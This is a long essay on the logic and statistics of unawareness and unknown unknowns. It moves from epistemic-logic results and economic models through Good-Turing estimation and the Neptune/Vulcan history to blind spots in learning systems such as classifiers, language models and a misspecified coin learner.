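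A more ordinary case is a nervous student in a history exam who learned the date of the Peace of Westphalia last week. When she sees the question she thinks of 1648, but she has no idea whether she remembered it or made it up. Suppose she did remember it, and that this is enough for her to know the date. Then she isn't ignorant of the date, but she is ignorant of whether she is ignorant of it. She also seems to know this, since she would say "I can't tell whether I know it". Without the third assumption, the first step of Fine's proof fails and the student's remark can be true. Fine shows that every combination of ignorance and knowledge at the different levels is then consistent. An agent could know that she was second-order ignorant, know that she knew it, and so on.

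If we give up the third assumption, the proofreader can also know, without contradiction, that at least one of her corrections is a mistake she hasn't noticed, even if the list is short.

But it doesn't help the physicist of 1910, who is ignorant about gamma rays and does not know that he is. By Fitch's argument, he can't know this about himself even if Williamson is right. The student can know about her state because she already doubts her answer, while the physicist has no such doubts. So Smithson's claim that we cannot attribute a present unknown unknown to ourselves holds in his case without the disputed assumption.

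### Asserting what one cannot know

Bragg's critics could truthfully have said that he was ignorant about gamma rays and did not know it. *We don't know we don't know* (Carrara, Chiffi and colleagues, 2019) develops a logic in which such a statement can be justified even though the ignorant person cannot know it.

In their logic, an assertion is justified if a proof of it exists, whether or not anybody has found the proof, so "there is a proof that p" differs from "the agent knows that p". The rule connecting the two is that if a statement has a proof, nobody knows it to be false. There could then be both a proof of p and a proof that the agent doesn't know p. Together, these would justify asserting "p, and the agent does not know it", which is Fitch's unknowable statement. The same method justifies asserting that the agent is second-order ignorant.

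This works only because the person making the assertion isn't the person who lacks the knowledge. If they were the same, she would have one proof entitling her to assert p and another entitling her to assert that she didn't know p. *We Don't Know We Don't Know* calls this a "puzzling situation" and avoids it by making the asserter an idealised figure and the knower an ordinary investigator. So the logic describes what could be justified from outside, and the physicist of 1910 can't use it to say anything about himself.

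Carrara and colleagues have scientists in mind. They quote the neuroscientist Stuart Firestein, who suspects that researchers were wrong to study smell with methods that had worked for sight and hearing, and says that nobody has any idea yet what strategy the brain uses instead. But a researcher who says "we have no idea how smell works" knows that she is ignorant about it, which is consistent with Fine's theorem. She can also know that her predecessors, who were sure of the old approach, were second-order ignorant, so it is hard to see why she would need a special logic.

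### Never having thought of it

So far the agent has had all the concepts she needs. Fine's logic guarantees this because it assumes that she knows every logical truth, including "gamma rays are gamma rays". The woman in Alexandria did not know that gamma rays are gamma rays, because she had no concept of them.

The formula for second-order ignorance applies to both her and the physicist of 1910. Neither knew whether Bragg's theory was true, and neither knew that they didn't know. The economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini used a similar formula in 1994 to *define* unawareness. On their definition, you are unaware of something if you don't know it and don't know that you don't know it.

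Wesley Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, objects that this definition makes people unaware of whatever they are overconfident about. Suppose an investor wrongly believes that he knows a firm is profitable. He doesn't know that it is profitable, because it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he may be thinking about it constantly. Holliday suggests that the investor may well be unaware of something else, such as a clever kind of fraud. If he thought of it, he might realise that none of his checks had ruled it out.

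An alternative is to leave unawareness undefined and ask what must be true of it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, did this for the models economists usually use to represent knowledge. Their reason was practical, since a contract can't include a clause about something that neither party has thought of. In their example, a man having a house built doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid him to put the driveway where he wants it. He doesn't know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know about them.

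The usual model starts with a set of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event is a set of states, so the event "it rains" consists of all the states in which it rains. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has occurred, and U(E) is the set of states in which she is unaware of E. The symbol ¬ means "all the other states", so ¬K(E) is the set of states in which she doesn't know E. Ω is the set of all states, or the trivial event, which always occurs, and ∅ is the empty set, which never occurs.

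Dekel and colleagues propose three conditions:

1. If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) and U(E) ⊆ ¬K¬K(E), where ⊆ means "is contained in".
2. She never knows that she is unaware of a specific event: K(U(E)) = ∅.
3. If she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of it: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

All three seem reasonable for someone who has never thought of E, but they don't fit someone who has just heard of it. Dekel and colleagues mention a doctor who, fifty years earlier, had not foreseen a disease like AIDS. If somebody had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known at once that she didn't know.

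Now add that the agent always knows the trivial event, K(Ω) = Ω. Then nobody can be unaware of anything:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E))

¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(¬∅) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

In the first line, the first step follows from condition 3, and the second from condition 1 applied to U(E). The second line uses condition 2 and then the fact that she knows the trivial event. So there is no state in which she is unaware of any event E.

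To put the argument in words, suppose the Alexandrian is unaware of gamma rays. By condition 3, she is also unaware that she is unaware of them. By condition 1, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of them. But by condition 2, she never knows that she is unaware of gamma rays, so "she does not know that she is unaware of gamma rays" is true in every state. That makes it the trivial event, which she knows, and this contradicts the result from condition 1.

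Dropping the assumption that the agent knows the trivial event isn't enough to give a workable account of unawareness. Dekel and colleagues show that if we instead assume that an agent who knows an event also knows every event it implies, an agent who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing at all.

### What goes wrong

The model treats two statements as the same event whenever they are true in the same states. "It is raining or it isn't" is true in every state, and so is "the Alexandrian does not know that she is unaware of gamma rays". She knows the first, so in the model she also knows the second, though she couldn't have understood it. The same problem arose with William III and nuclear war, where adding a tautology to something he knew produced a sentence he couldn't have understood.

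Dekel and colleagues give a smaller example, a variation on the Holmes story in which the dog barks if a person breaks in and the cat howls if a dog does. One night neither makes a sound. Holmes concludes that there was no intruder, but Watson misses the significance of the silence and still thinks all three states are possible: a person broke in, a dog broke in, or nobody did. If a person or a dog breaks in, Watson hears the noise and knows it. On the silent night he doesn't know that a person broke in, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he can't rule out the state in which a person broke in and he knows it.

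Watson therefore seems to be unaware of the human intruder only on the silent night. The event "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" then consists of one state, the one in which nobody broke in. This is the same event as "there was no intruder", which Watson can think about, so the model implies that he is aware of being unaware of a human intruder in particular. Dekel and colleagues find this unreasonable, though they think it quite plausible that Watson knows there is *something* he is unaware of.

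There are several ways to respond to the theorem. Rathke's *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) revises the assumption that the agent knows the trivial event. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, by Peter Fritz and Harvey Lederman, argues that the theorem never showed what people took it to show. According to Holliday, Fritz and Lederman require the three conditions to hold only in some of the states, which makes unawareness possible.

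Holliday himself would weaken the first condition, for a reason that recalls Fitch. If she cannot possibly know an event, she fails to know it in every state. Her not knowing it is therefore the trivial event, which she knows. The first condition then implies that she is aware of the unknowable event, so people would have to be aware of every event they can't know, which is absurd. Holliday argues that the condition looks right only because we think of sentences. To understand the sentence "I don't know that there are gamma rays", you have to understand "there are gamma rays", but an event has no such parts because it is only a set of states. With a slightly weaker condition, he constructs models in which people can be unaware of things.

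### A lawsuit that only the owner has thought of

The most widely used repair, from Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's *Interactive Unawareness* (2004), replaces the single set of states with several, some richer than others. A state in a richer set settles more questions. An agent who is unaware of something reasons with a set whose states leave it out.

*Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014), a survey of the field, illustrates this with the sale of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner has thought of a possible lawsuit that would reduce the value by $20 a share, but doesn't know whether it will happen. The buyer has never thought of such a lawsuit.

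For now we need only two sets of states. The richer one has two states, "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit". The poorer one has a single state, which leaves lawsuits out. Whichever rich state is the real one, the owner considers both possible, so the lawsuit is a known unknown for him. The buyer considers only the poor state possible. This is true in both states the owner considers possible, so he knows that she is unaware of the lawsuit. She assumes that he sees the firm as she does.

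The impossibility proof no longer works. "The buyer does not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit" is true in both of the rich states. In the poor state it is neither true nor false, because no statement about lawsuits is true or false there. The buyer reasons with the poor state, so this statement isn't the trivial event for her and she doesn't have to know it. Holliday points out a drawback of this repair. In ordinary logic, "E, and either E or F" is equivalent to E, but in this model they can be different events, because F may introduce a subject that E doesn't mention. That may be acceptable, since a clause about nuclear war would have introduced a new subject for William III.

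In Schipper's full example the buyer has a secret too. She has thought of a possible innovation that would add $20 to the value of each share, and the owner hasn't. This takes four sets of states:

| Set of states | Number of states | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | 4 | The economist describing the sale |
| Lawsuit only | 2 | The owner |
| Innovation only | 2 | The buyer |
| Neither | 1 | The owner and the buyer, each to predict the other |

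Suppose the owner thinks the lawsuit has a 25% chance, so a share is worth $95 to him on average. The buyer gives the innovation a 25% chance, so a share is worth $105 to her. Both are happy to trade at $100. Normally a buyer should wonder why an owner who knows the firm better than she does wants to sell. But this buyer thinks the owner values a share at exactly $100 and has no reason to refuse, so his agreement doesn't surprise her. He thinks the same about her. Each believes the other has overlooked something, without suspecting that they have too.

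### Knowing that there is something

The buyer in this model is unaware of the lawsuit and does not suspect that she is missing anything. Many real buyers have seen other deals go wrong, so they expect that there is something they haven't thought of.

In papers of 2009 and 2013, Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo developed a logic for agents like this, building on an older approach by Ronald Fagin and Halpern. In that approach, each state has a list of the statements that the agent is aware of. She has *implicit* knowledge of whatever is true in all the states she can't rule out, but she really knows only what is also on her list. Schipper finds implicit knowledge hard to interpret, and compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it. The idea is easier to accept as an outsider's description of the agent than as something she could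 say about herself.

Halpern and Rêgo added the words "there is some statement such that". Holliday writes the result as K∃pUp, which means that the agent knows (K) that there is some statement p (∃p) of which she is unaware (Up).

Dekel and colleagues' second condition doesn't rule this out, and neither did Smithson's argument, because the claim doesn't mention any particular thing. To be aware of a statement, an agent has to be aware of everything it mentions, so the buyer can't even consider "I am unaware of the lawsuit". But she can consider "There is something I am unaware of", and she can know it if it is true in every state she can't rule out. In terms of the three grades of detection, the logic allows her to know that a gap exists without knowing its content.

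In the first version of the logic, an agent could know that she was unaware of something, or know that she wasn't, but she couldn't be unsure. Every state used the same language, so if her own list was also the same in every state she considered possible, it was either complete in all of them or incomplete in all of them. In the 2013 version, different states can have different languages. The buyer can then consider it possible that her list covers everything there is to say about the firm, and also possible that there is more to say, which seems closer to how most people feel before they sign a contract.

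Holliday mentions a similar logic by Yifeng Ding (2021) for a modest agent, such as the proofreader, who believes that at least one of her beliefs is false but does not know which.

These logics show that it would be consistent for the buyer to know that she is missing something, but they don't explain how she would find out. Some of the evidence she needs could come from the sale itself. If the owner offered to sell for $90 a share, nothing she had thought of would explain it, because she believes that he values a share at $100. His offer would be a clue from which she might reasonably conclude for herself that he knows something about the firm that has never occurred to her.

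She could also act on that conclusion without learning what he knows. The seller of a company often promises in the contract that the company has no undisclosed liabilities. A buyer can ask for that promise, and be compensated if it is false, without ever having thought of a lawsuit.

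## Can an agent estimate how much it is missing?

How much a promise about undisclosed liabilities is worth to a buyer depends on how likely she is to have missed something. Logic allows her to know that there is something she hasn't thought of, but she can't use it to estimate that likelihood. In some situations she can estimate it statistically, using only observations she already has.

### Species seen once

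Suppose a naturalist records 100 bird sightings in a forest. She has seen some species many times and 12 species only once. How likely is the next bird to belong to a species that isn't on her list?

If she estimates the chance of seeing each species by dividing its sightings by 100, she assigns all the probability to the species on her list and leaves none for those she has not seen, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out. Roy and Zeckhauser's decision makers had the same problem with outcomes they had not listed.

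Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a better method while breaking German codes at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. To estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, the Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. Here that gives 12/100, or 12%.

The number of species seen exactly once can be used to estimate the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species. If the naturalist writes each of her 100 sightings on a card, shuffles the cards and draws one, the species on it will be missing from the other 99 only if she has seen it just once. There are 12 such cards, so the chance is 12%. Since any of the 100 sightings could have come last, this is a fair estimate of how often a sighting is new after 99 others. For the sighting after all 100, the estimate is slightly too high on average, but *Concentration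 inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) puts the excess at less than one divided by the number of observations, which is one percentage point here.

A single estimate can still be well off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates that in the least favourable case, the average squared error is about 0.61 divided by the number of sightings. With 100 sightings, the typical error is about 8 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 5% or 20%. With 10,000, it is less than one point.

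Geneticists use the same quantity to decide how many more genomes to sequence to find a given share of human genetic variation, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses it to bound the errors of language models.

The method has an advantage over Hofweber's argument from the squirrel because its result depends on what the naturalist has missed. A creature that could represent every fact might also have accepted Hofweber's argument. If the naturalist had seen every species on her list at least twice, her estimate would be zero, and if 60 of her 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, it would be 60%. So she can detect from inside that species are missing, and roughly how likely her next sighting is to be one of them.

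She can sometimes also find out where the missing species are. Suppose she made half her sightings in the treetops and half on the ground, and no species lives in both. If ten of the 12 species seen once were in the treetops, her estimates would be 10/50, or 20%, for the treetops and 2/50, or 4%, for the ground, so she should spend her next week searching the treetops. But she learns almost nothing about what the missing species are like. She knows that they are birds because she only counted birds.

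All this assumes that her next sighting comes from the same forest under the same conditions. If she counts in June and migrants arrive in October, her estimate will not cover them.

Rare species can also make the estimate misleading. Suppose one species accounts for 999 in every 1,000 sightings in a forest, and a thousand rare species share the rest. After 100 sightings, a birdwatcher will probably have seen only the common species and estimate that there is no chance the next bird will be a new one. The true chance is 0.1%, so her error is small, but it may matter to her if she wants to count species. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* reports a proof that no method can reliably keep the error small relative to the chance itself in every possible forest, however long she watches.

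### Marked fish

A related method, capture–recapture, estimates how many individuals a population contains. A biologist catches ten fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. A week later she catches ten more, and two have marks. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, the ten fish she marked are probably about a fifth of the fish in the pond, so it holds about 50. She has caught 18 different fish, which leaves about 32 she has not caught.

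With numbers this small, the estimate depends heavily on luck. Three marked fish in the second catch would have given her an estimate of 33, and only one would have given 100.

The same reasoning works for two lists. If two birdwatchers each come back with 100 species and only five are on both lists, each has missed at least 95. If 99 are on both, they have probably seen most of the species they could have seen.

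The second birdwatcher is another observer, so the first has not detected the gap from inside. But one person can make both lists. The proofreader could mark the errors in a book, wait a month, and mark them again in a clean copy. If she finds 20 errors each time, and 16 are on both lists, she can estimate the total at 20 × 20/16, or 25. She has found 24 different errors, so about one remains.

Her estimate is probably too low, because the method assumes she is equally likely to catch every error. If she believes "supersede" is spelled with a c, she will miss that mistake in both readings, so it won't affect either count. A second proofreader would help, provided he doesn't share her mistaken beliefs about spelling.

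### What the trap cannot catch

Suppose the naturalist now collects beetles in jars sunk into the forest floor. Some species live only in the treetops and never fall in. After 1,000 beetles, she has seen every species in her jars dozens of times, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. That is a good estimate of the chance that the next beetle she catches will be a new species, but it doesn't cover the treetops. Her counts would be the same whether the treetops were full of beetles or had none, so she could not calculate from them which is the case.

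The Alexandrian was in this position with gamma rays. If she had written down the kind of light each time she saw some, her list would soon have included sunlight, moonlight, firelight and lightning many times each. Her estimate of the chance of seeing a new kind would have fallen to almost nothing, even though gamma rays were passing through her the whole time.

An animal that never falls into a trap can still affect something people observe. The naturalist may never catch a treetop beetle, but she might find holes in fallen leaves that none of the beetles she has caught could have made.

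### Uranus and Mercury

Astronomers found the planet Neptune in much this way, from its effect on Uranus. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) recounts that other astronomers had recorded it 17 times before then, mistaking it for a star. But no orbit would fit both the old observations and the new ones. By the 1840s, according to *The Uranus Problem*, Uranus was more than 100 arcseconds from its predicted position. Such a difference between prediction and observation is called a residual.

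Astronomers considered several explanations for Uranus's unexpected motion. Alexis Bouvard, who had calculated tables of the planet's motion, blamed careless early observers, but Uranus soon strayed even from the path he had worked out from modern observations. A single comet strike around 1781 would not explain why the planet's motion kept changing, and neither a heavy moon nor a medium that slowed the planet down fitted the data. The remaining explanations were that gravity worked differently so far from the sun or that another planet was pulling on Uranus. The Astronomer Royal, George Airy, was open to the first, according to *John Couch Adams* (2020).

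The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law of gravity. He assumed that there was another planet, at first placing it 38 times as far from the sun as the earth is, and worked backwards to the orbit that would best account for the unexplained errors in Uranus's predicted positions. George Airy asked him whether his planet would also explain why Uranus was at the wrong distance from the sun, and Le Verrier could answer at once. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest, working at the Berlin Observatory, searched the part of the sky he had indicated and found a "star" that was missing from their chart, about one degree from where he had predicted. It was Neptune, which is only about 30 times as far from the sun as the earth is.

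Le Verrier later found a residual in the orbit of Mercury too. Ridpath (2016), in *From the Editor*, calls what followed the first step in the overthrow of Newton's theory, and William Sheehan and Tony Misch tell the story in the same journal. In 1845 Mercury crossed the sun within 16 seconds of the time Le Verrier had calculated. The accuracy amazed the American astronomer who timed the crossing, but Le Verrier was so dissatisfied that he stopped the printing of his tables.

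Urbain Le Verrier published a better calculation of Mercury's orbit in 1859. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, and the pull of the other planets should move it by 527 arcseconds a century. It was moving 38 arcseconds more than that, a figure Simon Newcomb later corrected to 43. At that rate, the unexplained motion would take about three million years to complete a circle.

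Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the sun. He thought a planet there would be too bright for people to have missed, so he preferred a ring of small bodies. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him that he had watched a small dark spot cross the sun. Le Verrier went to question him and was convinced. He calculated an orbit for the new planet and named it Vulcan.

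Nobody saw Lescarbault's planet again. During an eclipse in 1878, James Watson and Lewis Swift each reported unknown objects near the sun, but their positions didn't match, so if both were right, there were four new planets. Most likely, both had seen ordinary stars. In 1908 an expedition from the Lick Observatory photographed 300 stars around the eclipsed sun, all of them already known.

Asaph Hall had meanwhile tried changing the law of gravity. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and Hall suggested replacing the exponent 2 with 2.00000016. The change accounted for Mercury's motion but gave the wrong motion for the moon. In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated the effect from his general theory of relativity, in which matter curves space and time, and got 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

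So the same astronomer reasoned in the same way twice and was right only once. A prediction about a planet depends on several assumptions together, including the law of gravity, the list of known planets and the accuracy of the telescopes. A residual shows that something in this set is wrong but not which part. Lahav and Massimi (2014), in *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*, explain that philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, and they compare several cases:

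| Residual | A missing object? | A missing theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Uranus's orbit | Neptune | Altered gravity, ruled out |
| Mercury's orbit | Vulcan, ruled out | General relativity |
| Angular momentum missing after a kind of radioactive decay | The neutrino, a particle | Failure of a conservation law, ruled out |
| Outer parts of galaxies rotating too fast | Dark matter? | Altered gravity? |

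The physicist Pierre Duhem thought that scientists have to use "good sense" to choose between the two kinds of explanation. They can do a little better by testing a further prediction from each one. Astronomers found Neptune where Le Verrier had predicted, but they never found Vulcan, another planet he proposed. Ruling out Vulcan took decades of eclipse observations, partly because astronomers could have missed it if it was small or if clouds blocked their view.

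The two columns also differ in the kind of ignorance involved. Le Verrier had the concept of a planet and lacked only Neptune's position. Nobody in 1859 had the concept of curved spacetime, so nobody could have listed the right explanation of Mercury's orbit. The residual was the same kind of evidence in both cases, a small difference between a planet's observed and calculated motion.

A residual is therefore good evidence that something is missing, but weaker evidence of where. Astronomers knew that something was wrong in their account of Mercury's motion. Le Verrier could be more precise only by assuming that an unseen body was the cause, and from this assumption he calculated a definite orbit for a planet that did not exist.

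Einstein worked out what was missing without a new instrument. Newcomb had published the figure of 43 arcseconds in 1882, and Einstein was already trying to explain it in 1907. But he needed eight years to develop a new concept, so this is not quite detection from inside, which allows only the concepts an agent already has. It does show that people can sometimes develop a concept they lack by thinking, without learning it from someone who already has it.

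The Alexandrian had no such opportunity. A residual requires a prediction precise enough to fail, and gamma rays caused none of her predictions to fail.

### Theories nobody had thought of

An agent whose predictions are all coming true can still look at how often it has missed things before. The proofreader did this when she reasoned from her earlier books. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford makes a similar argument about science in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), which has four steps:

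1. Scientists often accept a fundamental theory because it explains the evidence better than every rival they have thought of.
2. This is a good way to find the true theory only if they have thought of it.
3. In the past, scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that later scientists accepted. As Votsis puts it in a review, the evidence of the time supported these alternatives roughly as well as it supported the theories people held.
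4. Today's scientists are probably no better at thinking of every alternative, so they are probably missing some too.

One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, which *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Stanford, 2006) discusses in detail. Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the same parts in the child. On this theory, a girl has her mother's nose because some of the particles that formed her nose came from her mother's.

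Biologists now think that the mother's nose and the daughter's both developed from copies of the same inherited material, and that the mother's nose did not contribute to her daughter's. Similarly, if you find two identical photocopies, you might think one was copied from the other when both were copied from the same original. Stanford argues that Darwin never thought of a common cause of this kind, rather than considering it and rejecting it.

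Darwin called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis", so it may be weak evidence about theories that scientists have tested thoroughly. Newton's law of gravity is harder to dismiss. It had passed nearly every test for more than two centuries, and many able people had worked on it, but none of them had thought of general relativity.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, replies that the historical part of Stanford's argument has the same form as the older pessimistic induction, according to which our best theories are probably false because past theories were. He thinks that people who believe in science can answer both arguments by being more selective about which parts of a theory they believe. For example, Newton was wrong about what gravity is, but his equations give almost the same orbit for Uranus as Einstein's.

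This reply is reasonable if we can tell in advance which parts of a theory will last. But nineteenth-century astronomers would probably have named Newton's absolute space and time among the safest parts of his physics.

Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues instead that the risk of a missing rival varies between theories, depending on how scientists organise their work and how long they have had to find an alternative. Suppose we think a theory is as likely as not to have a good undiscovered rival. If scientists would have had an 80% chance of finding such a rival by now if it existed, their failure to find one lowers the chance that it exists to about 17%. If they would have had only a 10% chance, their failure lowers it only to about 47%.

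So a theory that a few people proposed last year deserves more suspicion than one that thousands of people have tried to replace. But the calculation requires an estimate of how likely scientists were to find a rival theory, and they could easily overestimate this if the rival needs a concept that none of them has. The naturalist would make the same mistake if she took her empty jars as evidence that there were no treetop beetles.

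Stanford's argument gives some reason to expect that theories are missing, probably about things that people cannot observe directly, but it does not identify the missing theories.

### Leaving room for something else

If an agent has good reason to think it has missed a possibility, it could reserve some probability for "something I have not thought of". Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. For example, an astronomer in 1860 might give a 45% chance to a planet inside Mercury's orbit, 45% to a ring of small bodies and 10% to something else.

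It is harder to say what she should do when evidence arrives. By Bayes's rule, she should multiply the probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and then rescale the results to add up to one. Say she searches during an eclipse and sees nothing. If there were a planet, she would have had a 10% chance of missing it. If there were small bodies, the chance would have been 80%, because they would have been faint. But it is unclear how likely she was to see nothing if the explanation was something else.

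"Something else" covers every theory that nobody has proposed. Some of them, like general relativity, would lead her to expect an empty sky, while others might involve an unfamiliar kind of bright object. To get the likelihood of this catch-all, she would have to average over these theories, giving more weight to the more plausible ones, but she can't list them. The table shows how much depends on the likelihood she chooses.

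| Hypothesis | Before the eclipse | After, if the catch-all's likelihood is 10% | After, if it is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 45% | 11% | 9% |
| Ring of small bodies | 45% | 87% | 71% |
| Something else | 10% | 2% | 20% |

The same observation could either reduce her confidence in the catch-all almost to zero or double it. In both cases, the ring ends up eight times as likely as the planet. She can compare the theories she has without knowing anything about the ones she lacks, but she can't tell how probable her favourite is overall.

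Her initial 10% is not easy to justify either. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, mention a proposal by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin to base the figure on how often the agent has overlooked things before. The naturalist can do this with birds, because she has 100 comparable sightings. By 1915 astronomers had only two comparable planets to go on, and they had thought of the right explanation for one of them.

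Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all makes sense from the agent's point of view. To understand "none of the above", she would seem to need an idea of the full set of possibilities, and by assumption she can't describe part of it. They admit that this objection may prove too much, since people believe many things they could not spell out. They conclude that an agent may have a catch-all, but that no one has shown that a rational agent must have one. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the case against catch-alls fails. She thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning can treat a new idea as a finer division of possibilities the agent already had in rough form.

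The buyer of the firm could understand "undisclosed liabilities" without a theory of this kind, because she knew what a liability was and that somebody would have to pay for it under the contract. "Some other theory of gravity" is more abstract, but an astronomer could at least have said what such a theory would have to explain.

### When a new possibility turns up

An agent also needs a way to revise its probabilities when it thinks of a new possibility. Bayes's rule doesn't provide one, because it only adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses the agent is already considering. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which the relative odds of the old possibilities should stay the same when a person becomes aware of new ones.

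Suppose you are going to a cinema that shows one foreign film each night. You think there is a 50% chance that tonight's is in German, 25% that it is in French and 25% that it is in Italian. Then it occurs to you that it could be in Danish, and you give that a 20% chance. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the other languages share the remaining 80% in the same proportions as before, so German gets 40% and French and Italian get 20% each. The rule doesn't determine what chance to give Danish.

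This seems sensible, because the idea of a Danish film is no reason to favour German over French. But Steele and Stefánsson point out that a new idea can be a reason to favour one old possibility over another. In one of their examples, your partner tells you she has to work late, but you happen to see her going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are probably having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party for you, which had not crossed your mind.

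Suppose you had put the chance of an affair at 80% and the chance that they were just friends at 20%, which is odds of four to one. Karni and Vierø's rule would keep those odds. But planning a party is something friends do, and it would explain why your partner lied about working late, so you might now reasonably put the chance of an affair at 30% and the chance that they are just friends at 70%.

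A defender of the rule could say that you first became aware of the party and kept the odds as they were, and then learned something that changed them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you learned nothing in the second step, because you saw nothing new and heard only that there might be a party.

Defenders could also limit the rule to new ideas that have no bearing on the old comparison, like the Danish film. The rule would then be safe but not very useful, since the agent would have to judge whether a new idea was relevant before applying the rule. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a different problem for the rule and argues that no plausible restriction will save it.

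This matters for the catch-all too. If you had kept back 10% for something you hadn't thought of and divided the rest four to one in favor of an affair, you would have put the chance of an affair at 72% and probably been almost as upset. It would have been better to wait until your birthday before saying anything, because reserving probability for a new possibility doesn't prepare you for how it may change the odds between the old ones.

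## Can a learning system have a blind spot that it does not register?

A person who may have overlooked an explanation can keep back some probability for it. Many learning machines cannot, because their designers settled the possible answers in advance. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, mentions a neural network that has learned to sort pictures into cats and dogs. If you show it a pizza, it still has to answer "cat" or "dog", and it may be very confident. (A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them until the program's answers fit a set of examples.)

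What a learning system can be uncertain about depends on its inputs, the hypotheses it can represent and what its training rewards. A system cannot react to a difference that never reaches it. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two words before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should end with "her mind" and "his mind". The model receives only "out of" in both cases, so it must treat them alike and will be wrong at least half the time. It can express a sort of uncertainty by giving each ending a 50% chance, but it cannot represent that the first word of the sentence would show which ending is right.

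Today's language models receive text in chunks called tokens. The name DEEPSEEK might arrive as D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the name contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A gap in the inputs is not always permanent, since a related model, DeepSeek-R1, found the right answer by first spelling the name out letter by letter.

A program trained to tell cars from trucks gains nothing by learning what distinguishes either from a dog, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. If a dog shares the features the program uses to recognise trucks, the program may confidently call it a truck.

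### A thousand alternating tosses

The effect of limited hypotheses is easiest to see in a learner simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose it estimates a coin's chance of heads, p. It assumes that the tosses are independent and starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then sees 1,000 tosses that alternate between heads and tails without exception.

By Bayes's rule, the learner multiplies its belief in each value of p by p for every head and by 1 − p for every tail. After 500 of each, its belief in p is proportional to

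p⁵⁰⁰ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰

The learner's belief about the chance of heads peaks sharply at 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the learner is about 95% sure that the chance is between 0.47 and 0.53. The formula uses only the number of heads and tails, so shuffling the 1,000 results first would have led to the same belief.

The learner might still notice its mistake if its predictions did worse than it expected. We can measure its loss in bits. A learner loses one bit when an outcome it gave a probability of one half occurs, and nothing when it was certain of the outcome. Someone who believes a coin is fair therefore expects to lose one bit per toss. Over the 1,000 tosses, this learner loses about 1,005 bits, and the extra five come from the early tosses, when it was still estimating p. It would have lost exactly the same amount on any other ordering of 500 heads and 500 tails. So it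 registers no surprise, although a child watching the coin would soon have predicted every toss correctly.

The learner could detect the error from its data by counting how often the result changes from one toss to the next. If the tosses were independent and the coin fair, the result would change in about 500 of the 999 pairs of consecutive tosses, with a standard deviation of about 16. It changes in all 999, about 32 standard deviations more than expected. But the learner has no reason to count the changes, because under every hypothesis it considers, the order of the results contains no information about p.

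The learner could have detected the pattern if it had started by assigning even a one-in-a-billion probability to the hypothesis that each toss depends on the one before, with an unknown chance of switching. After 34 alternating tosses, this hypothesis would have been slightly more probable than independence, and after 40 it would have been about 70 times as probable. But Bayes's rule can never raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero.

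### The closest wrong hypothesis

The coin learner has a misspecified model, meaning that none of its hypotheses is true. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) describes a 1966 result about such learners by the statistician R. H. Berk. If the data come independently from one fixed source, the learner's belief concentrates in the long run on whichever of its hypotheses is closest to the truth. The closest hypothesis is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits a learner loses per observation by predicting with the hypothesis instead of the truth.

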